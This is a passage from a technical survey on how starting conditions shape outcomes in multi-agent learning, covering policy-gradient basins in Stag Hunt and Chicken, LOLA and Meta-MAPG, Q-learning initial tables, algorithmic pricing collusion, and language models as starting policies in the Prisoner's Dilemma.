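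Foerster and colleagues saw the same instability in 50 training runs on repeated Matching Pennies. Their naive learners ended with nearly deterministic strategies and never settled at the equilibrium. Average reward could not show this because the two players' rewards always sum to zero, but the spread of rewards across runs did, with a standard deviation of 0.37 per round.

### How large a basin is

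If starts are spread evenly over the square, the area of a basin is the probability of ending at its equilibrium. Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, calculated such areas exactly. In their Stag Hunt, the hare equilibrium attracts a share of

$$\frac{9 + 2\sqrt{3}\,\pi}{27} \approx 0.7364$$

of all starts, and stag attracts the remaining 26.4 per cent. These areas fit a game in which stag pays only if the partner hunts it with probability above 2/3, where the boundary is a curve that passes through the point (2/3, 2/3). With the factor $x(1-x)$ restored, as for a softmax policy gradient, the curve shifts and stag's share becomes about 29.8 per cent. Two naive learning rules can thus disagree about where the same start leads.

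However, an even spread of starting policies is a choice, and neural networks usually aren't initialized that way. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) note in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that typical random weights produce policies close to 50/50 in every state. In the game with the 2/3 threshold, all such starts lead to hare, even though stag's basin covers more than a quarter of the square.

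The payoffs also affect which equilibrium the agents reach. If hunting stag alone has a payoff of −10 instead of 0, the threshold in the Stag Hunt used here rises from 1/2 to 11/12, and two players who both start with a 0.8 probability of hunting stag end up hunting hare. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) proves that when the loss from hunting alone is large, policy gradient from a random start has a very low probability of finding the stag equilibrium, so restarting with new seeds is a poor way to look for it.

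### What a convergence theorem guarantees

The most general positive result for policy gradients in games is local. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, study games with any finite number of players and states, in which the players update after every episode. Write $\pi$ for the policies of all players together and $v(\pi)$ for all their gradients stacked into one vector. An equilibrium $\pi^*$ is stable if

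$$\langle v(\pi),\, \pi - \pi^* \rangle < 0$$

for every other $\pi$ close enough to it. In words, after any small displacement the players' combined gradient points back towards the equilibrium. The theorem then promises that some neighbourhood of $\pi^*$ exists from which learning converges to $\pi^*$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The experimenter can make $\delta$ as small as desired by taking small enough steps.

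Giannou and colleagues also prove convergence rates. If the equilibrium satisfies a somewhat stronger condition and the players estimate gradients only from their own rewards, the expected squared distance to it after $n$ episodes shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, given suitable step sizes. If every player acts deterministically at the equilibrium, a modified update reaches it exactly in a finite number of episodes.

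None of this determines which equilibrium the agents reach. Both pure equilibria of Chicken are stable, so the theorem applies equally to each, and a player who starts near one will probably stay near it. The theorem also gives no practical way to measure how large the neighbourhood is. In the Stag Hunt with the 1/2 threshold, the largest disc around the stag corner that fits inside its basin covers 39 per cent of the square, while the whole basin covers 50 per cent. Neither region can be drawn for a game with hundreds of parameters.

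Giannou and colleagues explain that their convergence guarantee is only local because most games have several equilibria and gradient learning can also end in cycles that are not equilibria. Sampling noise can push a run out of an equilibrium's basin of attraction for good, however close to the equilibrium it starts. Two runs from identical policies can therefore end at different equilibria, most often when they start near a boundary between basins. The proofs cover policies stored as tables of probabilities that the players update directly. The paper leaves open whether the guarantee holds for softmax and neural policies, which most experiments use.

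### Changing the rule moves the boundary

An equilibrium's basin of attraction depends on the learning rule as well as the game, and even a change of step size can alter it. If two players of Chicken start with the same policy, each swerving less than 6/7 of the time, the one with the larger step size reaches 6/7 first and ends up swerving, which leaves the slower learner with the higher payoff.

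Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced, changes the rule more deliberately. A LOLA agent assumes that the other agent is about to take one naive step, $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, and it maximises its own return after that step, $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$. Its own parameters affect the direction of the other agent's step, so it can gain by steering that step. A first-order approximation gives the update

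$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\bigr)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The first term is the naive gradient. The last term is the product of how much the first agent gains when the second changes its policy and how much the first agent can influence that change. The number $\eta$ is the step size the LOLA agent expects its opponent to use.

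In the Stag Hunt one can work out the effect by hand, if the gradients act directly on the probabilities. The first player's return is $V^1 = 2xy + 2y - x + 1$, and the LOLA direction is

$$(2y - 1) + 4\eta(1+x)$$

The added term is always positive, because hunting stag teaches the partner to hunt stag, which benefits the first player. If both players start at 0.4, the naive direction is −0.2 and they drift to hare. With $\eta = 0.1$, the direction is +0.36 and they move to stag. If both players use this rule, the dividing line moves from $x+y=1$ to $x+y=0.5$, and the share of starting points that lead to stag rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent. With $\eta$ above 0.25, the hare outcome is no longer stable, although it is still an equilibrium of the game.

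The same formula has different effects in the other games. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player can influence the other's incentive to defect, so the added term is zero and LOLA agents defect like naive ones. In Chicken, the term is $-7\eta(8-7x)$, which pushes each player to go straight, expecting the other to give way. If both players do this and $\eta$ exceeds about 0.11, the outcome where both go straight becomes stable, and each player loses 5 per round.

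Hutter found the same failure in experiments on Chicken, where first-order LOLA learners with a large $\eta$ learned to go straight because they wrongly predicted that the opponent would yield. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant and show that it can pull agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached. Their variant, Stable Opponent Shaping, reduces the steering term near such points. Its guarantee of convergence to stable points of the game is also local, covering only nearby starts.

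LOLA performs well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can influence the other's incentives by rewarding cooperation. In the experiments by Foerster and colleagues, mutual cooperation was worth −1 per round and mutual defection −2. From random starts, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98.

### Measuring the shift

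In May 2026, Shcherbinin and colleagues measured a basin directly using Meta-MAPG, a method related to LOLA that accounts for several future updates. Meta-MAPG adds two terms to the ordinary gradient. The own-learning term captures how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term captures how that policy affects the other agents' updates.

Pairs of agents were trained on the Stag Hunt from each of 441 starting points, arranged in a 21 by 21 grid. Cooperation on stag emerged from 27.0 per cent of the starting points under ordinary policy gradient and 42.6 per cent under Meta-MAPG. The starting points whose outcome changed lay along the boundary between the two outcomes under ordinary policy gradient, where a small change of direction early in training is enough to change which outcome a pair reaches. In 72 grid cells, Meta-MAPG led to cooperation on at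 least half of the seeds and ordinary policy gradient did not. The reverse did not happen in any cell.

To find out which term was responsible, they removed each in turn and compared the versions over 100 paired seeds:

| Learning rule | Success in Stag Hunt | Success in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
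| Both terms | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning term had no measurable effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the 95 per cent intervals for rules with and without the peer-learning term are far apart. In the Stag Hunt they overlap slightly (19 to 36 per cent against 33 to 52), but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, given the paired design and the absence of lost cells.

Two further controls support the result. Meta-MAPG takes larger early steps than ordinary policy gradient, so Shcherbinin and colleagues raised ordinary policy gradient's step size to match. With the larger steps, it reached cooperation from only 27.2 per cent of starts, against 43.3 per cent for Meta-MAPG. They also varied the strength of Meta-MAPG's added terms, and the share of starts that reached cooperation rose steadily from 29.8 per cent at zero to 62.8 per cent at the highest setting. Ordinary policy gradient's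 share ranged from 27 to 31 per cent across their experiments, so differences of a few points mean little.

Like LOLA's steering term, the peer-learning term does not vanish at an equilibrium, so leaving it on can shift the point where learning stops. Shcherbinin and colleagues propose switching it off once the agents are inside the desired basin. Doing so made no practical difference in the Stag Hunt, with 42.5 per cent success compared with 41.25 per cent when the term was left on.

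Their theory is less reliable than these measurements. They rely on a theorem by Giannou and colleagues that guarantees convergence only with high probability, but they state it as if convergence were certain. They also assume that the equilibrium lies at finite parameter values, whereas a softmax or sigmoid policy reaches a pure equilibrium only as its logits go to infinity.

The effect almost disappeared with neural networks. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained each rule with 25 seeds on five tasks, giving all rules the same starting weights for each seed. The rules performed about equally on three navigation and communication tasks. On a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, every run ended in mutual defection, although the agents in some runs cooperated briefly while their policies were still close to random.

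The remaining task came from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks must pass ingredients to each other. The peer-learning version had the highest mean return, at 4.77 against 3.10 for the baseline, but the median was zero for every rule. The peer-learning mean came almost entirely from one seed that scored 117, while the other 24 averaged about 0.1. Four baseline seeds succeeded, but none did in the version that switched the correction off at a fixed time, probably because its agents had not yet entered a good basin.

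### The same policies in other parameters

Zhao and colleagues show that two agents can start with exactly the same action probabilities and still learn different things, because gradient methods define the size and direction of each step in terms of the policy's parameters rather than those probabilities.

One experiment compared two forms of a policy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The original form has five logits, one for each state, and the rewritten form mixes these parameters with an invertible matrix. The rewritten form can express every policy that the original can. LOLA found tit-for-tat in all 20 runs with the original form but never with the rewritten one, even with the best step sizes the experimenters could find.

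The learned policies differ strikingly. The table gives the average probability of cooperating after training, for the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used:

| Learning rule and parameters | Opening round | After both cooperated | After only the other cooperated | After only the agent cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, original table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
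| LOLA, rewritten table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proximal LOLA, rewritten table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The first row is tit-for-tat. In the second, the agents defect almost everywhere and cooperate only after the other player has exploited them. Zhao and colleagues also gave two networks of the same architecture different weights that produced identical policies. After a single LOLA update, the policies were clearly different.

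The proposed remedy, Proximal LOLA, limits each update by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. Its ideal form always gives agents with the same policies the same update. The practical versions only approximate this and need many more simulated games for each update.

Naive learners are also sensitive to how their policies are parameterized. If one player's logit is $z = 2\theta$ instead of $z = \theta$, it moves four times as fast. In Chicken this has the same effect as a larger step size, and when both players start with the same probabilities, that player ends up swerving. To reproduce a result, researchers therefore need the parameterization and step sizes as well as the starting probabilities.

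### Early cooperation that does not last

Agents can also start outside every cooperative basin and still cooperate for a while, as Hutter's experiments on transparent opponents show. The agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can predict the other's action and respond to that prediction. Four probabilities describe an agent: how often it consults its prediction, how often it cooperates without consulting it, how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperates after predicting defection.

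From starts near 50/50, naive learners always learned to defect. Hutter then asked whether they could at least maintain cooperation if they began with it. The agents started with the first three probabilities at about 95 per cent and the last, cooperating after predicted defection, at about 5 per cent. This is close to a policy that cooperates with cooperators and is hard to exploit. (By Hutter's formula, such a pair actually cooperates only about two thirds of the time before training, because each prediction depends on a further prediction and the small errors add up.)

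Early in training, naive pairs and LOLA pairs both cooperated at high rates. After a few hundred steps the naive pairs began to cooperate less, while the LOLA pairs kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps.

The naive learners' own updates eroded their cooperation. Against a partner who nearly always reciprocates, unconditional cooperation earns slightly more than conditional cooperation because it avoids occasional mistaken retaliation. The naive gradient therefore makes each agent consult its prediction less often. The partner then has less reason to reward cooperation, and defection begins to earn more than cooperation. LOLA's extra term counteracts the shift toward unconditional cooperation by accounting for how an unconditional cooperator's partner will learn to defect.

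The result does not hold in every game. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhao and colleagues report that naive learners can learn tit-for-tat if they start close enough to it, but never if they start near 50/50. In Hutter's game, an experiment stopped after 100 steps would have shown cooperation under both rules, but not that only one could sustain it.

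## Starting value tables in Q-learning

A Q-learner's starting table can determine which equilibrium it reaches, even when the starting policy stays the same. For example, a greedy learner never explores. In every state it takes the action with the highest entry, so it is deterministic from its first move. After each round it updates only the entry for the action it took, so an untried action keeps its starting value as long as another action has a higher entry.

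The favourite's entry does change. If an action earns $r$ every time and leads back to the same state, its entry after $t$ updates is

$$Q_t = \frac{r}{1-\gamma} + \bigl(1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\bigr)^t\left(Q_0 - \frac{r}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each update moves the entry 1 per cent of the remaining distance towards 10. If the entry starts at 15 and the alternative's starts at 11, the first will eventually fall below the second, and the agent will try the alternative. If the alternative's entry starts at 9 instead, the agent will never try the alternative, even if it would earn 5 in every round.

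An optimistic start sets the table's entries higher than the rewards the actions earn. When the agent repeats an action, its entry falls until another is higher, and the agent switches. If the entries start too low, which is a pessimistic start, the entry for the first action the agent takes rises above the others, and the agent has no reason to try the rest. A table of zeros is pessimistic whenever the rewards are positive.

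Exploration gradually replaces starting values, but faster for some entries than for others. After $n$ updates, an entry directly retains a fraction $(1-\alpha)^n$ of its starting value, which at $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 1 per cent after 44 updates. The starting table can also affect the entry indirectly, because each update uses the entries for the next state. Those 44 updates can take a long time if the state is rare. Suppose two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma both prefer to defect in every state, and each cooperates by chance in 5 per cent of rounds. Each player then cooperates after mutual cooperation about once in 8,000 rounds, so 44 updates of that entry take about 350,000 rounds.

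### From defection to cooperation with one shared table

Bertrand and colleagues work out exactly which starting tables lead greedy learners from defection to cooperation. In their version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the agent choose actions from one shared table. Both start with a policy of always defecting, and play begins in the state that follows mutual defection.

Write CC for the state after mutual cooperation and DD for the state after mutual defection. On the way to cooperation, the agents pass through a policy called lose-shift, which cooperates after DD and defects otherwise. They finish at Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after CC as well. The theorem guarantees this path if the starting values satisfy

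$$\frac{r_{DD}}{1-\gamma} < Q_0(DD,C) < L < Q_0(CC,C) < \frac{r_{CC}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad L = \frac{r_{DD}+\gamma\, r_{CC}}{1-\gamma^2}$$

and if $Q_0(DD,D)$ is below $Q_0(CC,C)$. Here $r_{CC}$ and $r_{DD}$ are the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, defecting forever is worth 10 and cooperating forever is worth 30. Alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection, is worth about 19.5. These are the three limits, so the starting value of cooperating must lie between 10 and 19.5 after mutual defection and between 19.5 and 30 after mutual cooperation.

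Take a table in which cooperating after DD starts at 11 and defecting there at 15, while cooperating after CC starts at 22 and defecting there at 25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agents play as follows:

| Rounds | Previous outcome | Both agents now | Entry that changes | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 161 | Both defected | Defect | Defecting after DD | 15 falls to 10.99 |
| 162, 164, 166, 168 | Both defected | Cooperate | Cooperating after DD | 11 rises to 15.4 |
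| 163, 165, 167 | Both cooperated | Defect | Defecting after CC | 25 falls to 21.8 |
| 169 onwards | Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperating after CC | 22 rises towards 30 |

If the 11 is instead a 9 and everything else stays the same, the entry for defecting after DD falls towards 10 and never drops below 9, so the agents defect forever. Both tables rank defection first in every state, so the starting policy is the same in both cases. The outcomes differ only because of the value assigned to an action that neither agent had taken.

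The starting table also determines how the final policy punishes a deviation. Pavlov defects after a round in which the players acted differently, which reduces the gain from exploiting it. But two greedy agents that share one table always choose the same action, so they never visit those states or update their entries. They learn to cooperate after CC and DD but keep their initial response to a deviation.

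Bertrand and colleagues suggest obtaining a suitable starting table by first training the agents while they choose between the two actions at random. With the payoffs used here, this gives values of 25 for defecting and 24 for cooperating in every state. The 24 is above the upper limit of 19.5 for cooperating after mutual defection, but at a learning rate of 0.1 the agents still settle on Pavlov after 21 rounds, so that limit is not necessary. The lower limit of 10 is necessary for agents that never explore.

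The guarantee is weaker when the agents explore. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, the agents reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to $1/\alpha$. Lose-shift is a poor form of cooperation, because two agents that follow it alternate between earning 3 and earning 1, and it is not a stable policy for these learners. In simulations with a discount factor of 0.6, Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 pairs for 2,000 rounds at each combination of rates. Cooperation became more common as the two rates fell, and it never emerged at an exploration rate of 0.2, where Pavlov is no longer stable.

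The same path appeared with neural networks. Training for 500 iterations against an opponent that acted at random set the network's starting policy, which was to always defect. The network then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01, and it reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

The proofs depend on self-play, in which both agents use the same table. Greedy agents with separate but identical tables would behave the same way, since their tables would never diverge. If the tables do differ, one agent may start cooperating after mutual defection while the other continues to defect. The first agent then earns 0, both defect in the next round, and the cycle repeats. As it does, the first agent's entry for cooperating moves towards 4.7, so the agent eventually goes back to defecting unless its partner switches first. Bertrand and colleagues point to simulations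 by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) in which learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time. Those learners moved between several policies but played Pavlov more than any other, and no one has yet extended the theorem to them.

### High prices that nobody undercuts

Economists also study Q-learners that set prices for competing firms. In each period, every firm sees the previous period's prices and then chooses its own from a short list. Keeping prices high corresponds to cooperating, and undercutting a rival to defecting. If the firms set prices only once, the competitive price is an equilibrium.

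High prices alone do not show what the firms' algorithms have learned. *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls collusion genuine when firms keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts, and spurious when undercutting would be profitable but the algorithms have failed to discover this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two grim-trigger players collude genuinely, while two agents that cooperate only because they have never tried defecting collude spuriously.

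The experiment that drew attention to the subject was *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the same group. They set each starting entry to the discounted profit a firm would earn if it always charged that price and its rivals chose theirs at random:

$$Q_0(s,p) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{|A|^{\,n-1}}\sum_{p_{-i}} \pi_i(p,\,p_{-i})$$

Here $n$ is the number of firms, $|A|$ the number of prices on the list, $p_{-i}$ the rivals' prices and $\pi_i$ the firm's profit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the same rule gives 15 for cooperating and 25 for defecting in every state. If two agents started with this table and never explored, they would defect at first and later learn to cooperate after mutual defection. After mutual cooperation they would always defect, because the starting value of 15 is too low for them ever to try cooperating in that state.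 They would therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection forever.

The firms in that experiment did explore, however. They chose every price at random at first and gradually explored less, so learning revised many of the starting values. When the experimenters later forced one firm to cut its price, its rival retaliated, which is evidence of genuine collusion. The algorithms needed a great many periods to learn to collude. Den Boer and others have argued that the time required is implausibly long for a real market, according to *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026).

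In November 2026, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, proved that the starting table and a short run of luck can be enough. In their model, any number of firms have separate tables and remember the last period's prices. The firms experiment until a deadline, using a softmax over their estimates, and are greedy afterwards. They charge a given high price forever if two conditions hold at the deadline:

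- That price has the highest entry in two states: the state the firms are in, and the state that follows when they all charge it.
- In the second of those states, no other price has an entry above $\pi^C/(1-\gamma)$, where $\pi^C$ is a firm's profit in each period when all of them charge the high price.

Both conditions concern what the firms have learned, and neither requires undercutting to be unprofitable. Once both conditions hold, the firms stop trying other prices, so they can no longer correct a mistaken entry in their value tables.

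The starting table alone can satisfy these conditions. Chica and colleagues consider tables with random entries and calculate how far learning could move any entry before the deadline. If the high price's entry exceeds every alternative's by more than twice that amount in every state, and the alternatives' entries are not too large, the high price keeps the highest entry until the deadline, whatever the sequence of experiments. Random tables meet these requirements with positive probability.

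The proof gives only a weak lower limit on that probability. For two firms and two prices, the limit is below 1 in 256, and with 15 prices, as in the 2020 experiment, it is practically zero. The result also requires very little learning before the deadline. The learning rates over all periods of experimentation must add up to less than 1/4, which allows at most 24 periods at a rate of 0.01. The starting values are decisive in such a short phase, but the theorem does not cover firms that experiment for longer.

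A second result starts from a table of zeros, which favours no price. Suppose that every firm happens to choose the high price in every period before the deadline. Its entry grows, while the entries for undercutting remain at zero because no firm has tried it. In period $t$ of such a run, firm $i$ chooses the high price again with a probability of at least

$$q_{i,t} = \frac{e^{y_{i,t}/\beta_t}}{e^{y_{i,t}/\beta_t} + m}$$

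where $m$ is the number of alternative prices, $\beta_t$ is the temperature of the softmax and $y_{i,t}$ is a lower estimate of what the firm has by then learned about repeating the high price. Multiplying these probabilities over all firms and all periods before the deadline gives a lower limit on the probability of locking in the high price. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten rounds of experimentation, a learning rate of 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the limit comes to about 0.08 per cent. It rises with faster learning, less exploration or a larger profit from the high price.

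This collusion is spurious. If a firm undercut after the deadline, its rivals would usually be in a state where all their entries are still zero, so they would choose their next prices at random instead of retaliating. A test for punishment would find none, even though prices would have been high since experimentation ended.

The same mechanism can also lock in the competitive price, because the argument applies to any price that earns a positive profit. In the example above, the corresponding limit for permanent defection is about 0.002 per cent. The limit for cooperation is about 40 times as large, but this ratio does not measure how much more likely cooperation is, because each limit counts only one of many paths. The same starting table can lead to either outcome, depending on which prices the firms happen to try. The argument fails if the competitive price earns no profit, as in the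 textbook case where firms compete prices down to cost, because the table entry for that price then never rises above zero.

### Exploration, coupling and inflated values

Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute seemingly collusive prices to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms. They argue that learners that stop exploring too early keep poor estimates of the alternatives. The lock-in from a table of zeros is an extreme example. They also argue that even an apparent scheme of reward and punishment may be a by-product of learning. If this explanation is right, starting values matter because learners explore too little to overwrite them, and better exploration should weaken their effect.

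A comparison by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), which Chica and colleagues describe, supports this view. In a simple market, algorithms that learned only from the prices they charged could sustain prices close to those of a monopoly. Algorithms that also updated the entries for prices they had not charged, using the profit those prices would have earned, priced competitively. The second kind of algorithm updates the value of every price in the states it visits, so pessimistic starting values there cannot keep prices high.

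Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) propose another mechanism, "spontaneous coupling", in which the learners' errors become correlated, so the learners tend to switch actions together. It can arise in agents with no memory of past rounds, which have one entry for each action. Suppose two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma and have recently cooperated. While both defect, their entries for defecting fall. Because they rarely explore, their entries for cooperating are out of date and still high. Both agents therefore switch back to cooperating at about the same time. Eventually one defects by chance, earns 4 and keeps defecting. The other follows, and the cycle starts again.

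According to Bertrand and colleagues' summary, mutual defection is always an equilibrium in an averaged version of this model, and no equilibrium exists in which the agents strictly prefer to cooperate. For some payoffs and exploration rates, the averaged model also has a resting point at which the two entries are equal and the agents cooperate part of the time. The starting values may influence whether the agents reach it. Cooperation can continue after those values have been overwritten, because each cycle produces new out-of-date estimates.

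Inflated starting values can produce cooperation in memoryless agents even without such a cycle. Suppose two identical greedy agents start with entries of 40 for both actions, although permanent cooperation is worth 30 and permanent defection 10. At a learning rate of 0.1, a round of mutual cooperation lowers the entry for cooperating by 0.1, and a round of mutual defection lowers the entry for defecting by 0.3. The agents always take the action with the higher entry, which keeps the two entries close together as they fall, so the agents cooperate in about three rounds for every round of defection.

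As the values approach 30, each act of cooperation lowers the entry for cooperating by less, and the share of cooperation rises. The values take about 270 rounds to fall from 40 to 31, and the agents cooperate in about 230 of those rounds, or 85 per cent. At a learning rate of 0.01, the fall takes ten times as long. The starting values cause the whole effect in this case, though an experimenter who saw only the rate of cooperation might take it for a learned strategy. The agents cannot punish anyone, because they do not remember earlier rounds. Exploration would undermine the effect, since an agent that defects alone earns 4 and raises its entry for defecting.

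### Slow updates and the basin of grim trigger

Even when learners estimate values perfectly, the size of the starting entries can decide the outcome. Martucci and colleagues study agents that keep their policies fixed for a long batch of rounds while learning the value of each action against the other agent's current policy. After the batch, each agent moves the values it acts on a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards those it has just learned. With $\alpha = 1$, it replaces the old values completely, so only the ranking of actions in the starting table matters. With a small $\alpha$, it must close the gap between its starting entries before its policy can change.

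To make the problem tractable, they give the agents a coarse memory with two states: either both players cooperated in the last round, or at least one defected. Each agent then has four possible policies, which makes 16 starting pairs. In the range of discount factors and exploration rates they analyse, there are two equilibria, grim trigger and always defecting. (With one round of memory, grim trigger can return to cooperation if both players happen to cooperate by chance.)

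Suppose one player starts with grim trigger and the other with always defecting. Each player's best response is to adopt the other's policy, so the outcome depends on who switches first. With the payoffs used here, a discount factor of 0.9 and negligible exploration, cooperating after mutual cooperation is better by 17 against a grim-trigger player, while defecting is better by 1 against a player who always defects. The defector's values therefore move much faster, and the defector switches first unless the starting gap between its two action values is more than 17 times as large as the other player's.

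When each update completely replaces the old value, this pair is equally likely to end at either equilibrium. When updates are very small, the probability of ending at grim trigger is about 97 per cent, according to the formula in Martucci and colleagues.

Across all 16 pairs, exactly 1/4 of starts lead to grim trigger under complete replacement. By the theorem, this share is between 1/16 and 3/4 for any smaller $\alpha$. The lower bound corresponds to the one pair in which both players already follow grim trigger. Slow updating makes more starts lead to grim trigger for some payoffs and to always defecting for others, depending on the gaps between the learned values, so it does not favour cooperation in general.

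Simulations from 2,000 random starting tables per setting agreed with these bounds. They used exact values instead of the estimates agents would get from finite batches, so the numbers do not apply directly to ordinary Q-learning. The starting table is decisive here because agents with exact values never leave an equilibrium once they reach it, even though they keep exploring.

### How long the start lasts

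Ordinary Q-learners with fixed learning and exploration rates do leave the policies they reach, because a run of unusual rounds can reverse the ranking of two table entries. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) therefore ask in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* what share of the time such agents spend in each policy, instead of where they end up. Their agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with separate tables and one round of memory.

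They propose that agents spend more time at an equilibrium that is harder to leave, and they measure this by the smallest gap between the two entries in any state. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and little exploration, the smallest gap is 1 when both agents always defect. When both play Pavlov, it is $2\gamma - 1$, or 0.8 at a discount factor of 0.9. Pavlov is the more stable of the two only if

$$\gamma > \frac{(r_{DC}-r_{CC}) + (r_{DD}-r_{CD})}{r_{CC}-r_{DD}}$$

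where $r_{DC}$ is the payoff from defecting alone and $r_{CD}$ the payoff from cooperating alone. With these payoffs the right-hand side equals 1, so no discount factor is high enough. The rule therefore predicts that defection will dominate in the long run, even though a well-chosen starting table takes the greedy learners of Bertrand and colleagues to Pavlov in the same game. If mutual cooperation paid 3.5 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 0.6, or to about 0.77 at an exploration rate of 0.1.

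The rule is a heuristic, but it predicted the simulation results well. Meylahn and Schäfer used it to predict whether cooperative or uncooperative policies would dominate in 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. It scored about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. It was better at predicting when mutual defection would take up most rounds (about 0.95) than when mutual cooperation would (0.6 to 0.7).

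They also tested directly whether the effect of the starting table fades. For each setting, they ran ten starting tables for 200 million periods. One was optimistic, with every entry at the highest payoff, and one was pessimistic, with every entry at the lowest. Three held the exact values for always defecting, grim trigger and Pavlov, and the other five were random. They counted the effect as gone if the share of time spent in each of the five main pairs of policies differed by less than 5 percentage points across all ten runs.

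When the learning and exploration rates were both about 0.1 or higher, the agents generally passed this test, though less reliably at a discount factor of 0.85. When both rates were small, the runs could still differ at the end. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, for a small enough learning rate, the agents keep returning to every pair of policies in which each is a best response to some policy. They conjecture that the long-run share of time spent at each pair is the same for all starts. Even if they are right, the start can matter for longer than any experiment or market lasts. For a firm that changes its price every minute, 200 million periods is about 380 years.

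## Pretrained language models as starting policies

The experimenter chooses a Q-table's initial values, whereas a pretrained language model starts with a policy for almost any game that a prompt can describe, because its earlier training has given every possible answer some probability.

### From a prompt to a policy

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used a short prompt to make gemma-2-2b-it play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt contains a description of a game with another agent, a payoff table, both players' last actions and a request for either "action1" or "action2". It never uses the words "cooperate" and "defect". Only the last actions change from round to round, so they serve as the state.

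A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. If an action label consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the probability of that action is

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^{m} P\bigl(w_i \mid \text{prompt}(s),\, w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}\bigr)$$

The whole prompt affects every factor, so new labels can change the policy even when the payoffs stay the same, as Garcia Segura and colleagues found.

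The model can also give an answer that is neither label. Tennant and colleagues gave such answers a reward of −6, which in effect adds a third action to the game. Suppose an untrained model cooperates with probability 0.6, defects with probability 0.1 and gives an invalid answer with probability 0.3, and its partner cooperates half the time. The average reward is 1.5 for cooperating, 2.5 for defecting and −0.65 for the whole policy. If each answer had its own logit, the logit for cooperating would rise at a rate of $0.6 \times 2.15 = 1.29$ and the logit for defecting at $0.1 \times 3.15 = 0.32$. Cooperation would become more common early in training, even though defecting has a higher average reward, because the model would mainly be learning to give valid answers.

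Some experimenters let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The probability of an action is then an average over all the reasoning the model might write. A model could be almost certain of its action by the end of each piece of reasoning and still cooperate in only half of all games, because different reasoning can lead to different actions. Experimenters therefore have to sample many complete answers to measure the policy, since the probabilities of the final token would make it look nearly deterministic.

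Sampling settings also affect the starting policy. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, and a top-p rule keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. If an agent chooses between two one-token labels with a temperature of 0.7 and then a top-p of 0.8, any label that had a probability above about 73 per cent becomes certain, and the agent never tries the other.

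### Cooperation before any training on games

Changing a single word in the prompt can move a model from frequent defection to constant cooperation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o to write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and ran them as programs for 1,000 rounds. Strategies written to be "aggressive" cooperated with each other in 30 per cent of rounds, "neutral" ones in 99 per cent and "cooperative" ones in 100 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's neutral strategies scored 2.98 per round against each other, close to the 3 for mutual cooperation. When the model first had to criticise and rewrite them, they scored 2.50. These results are for strategies written in advance, and the same model may behave differently when it chooses one move at a time.

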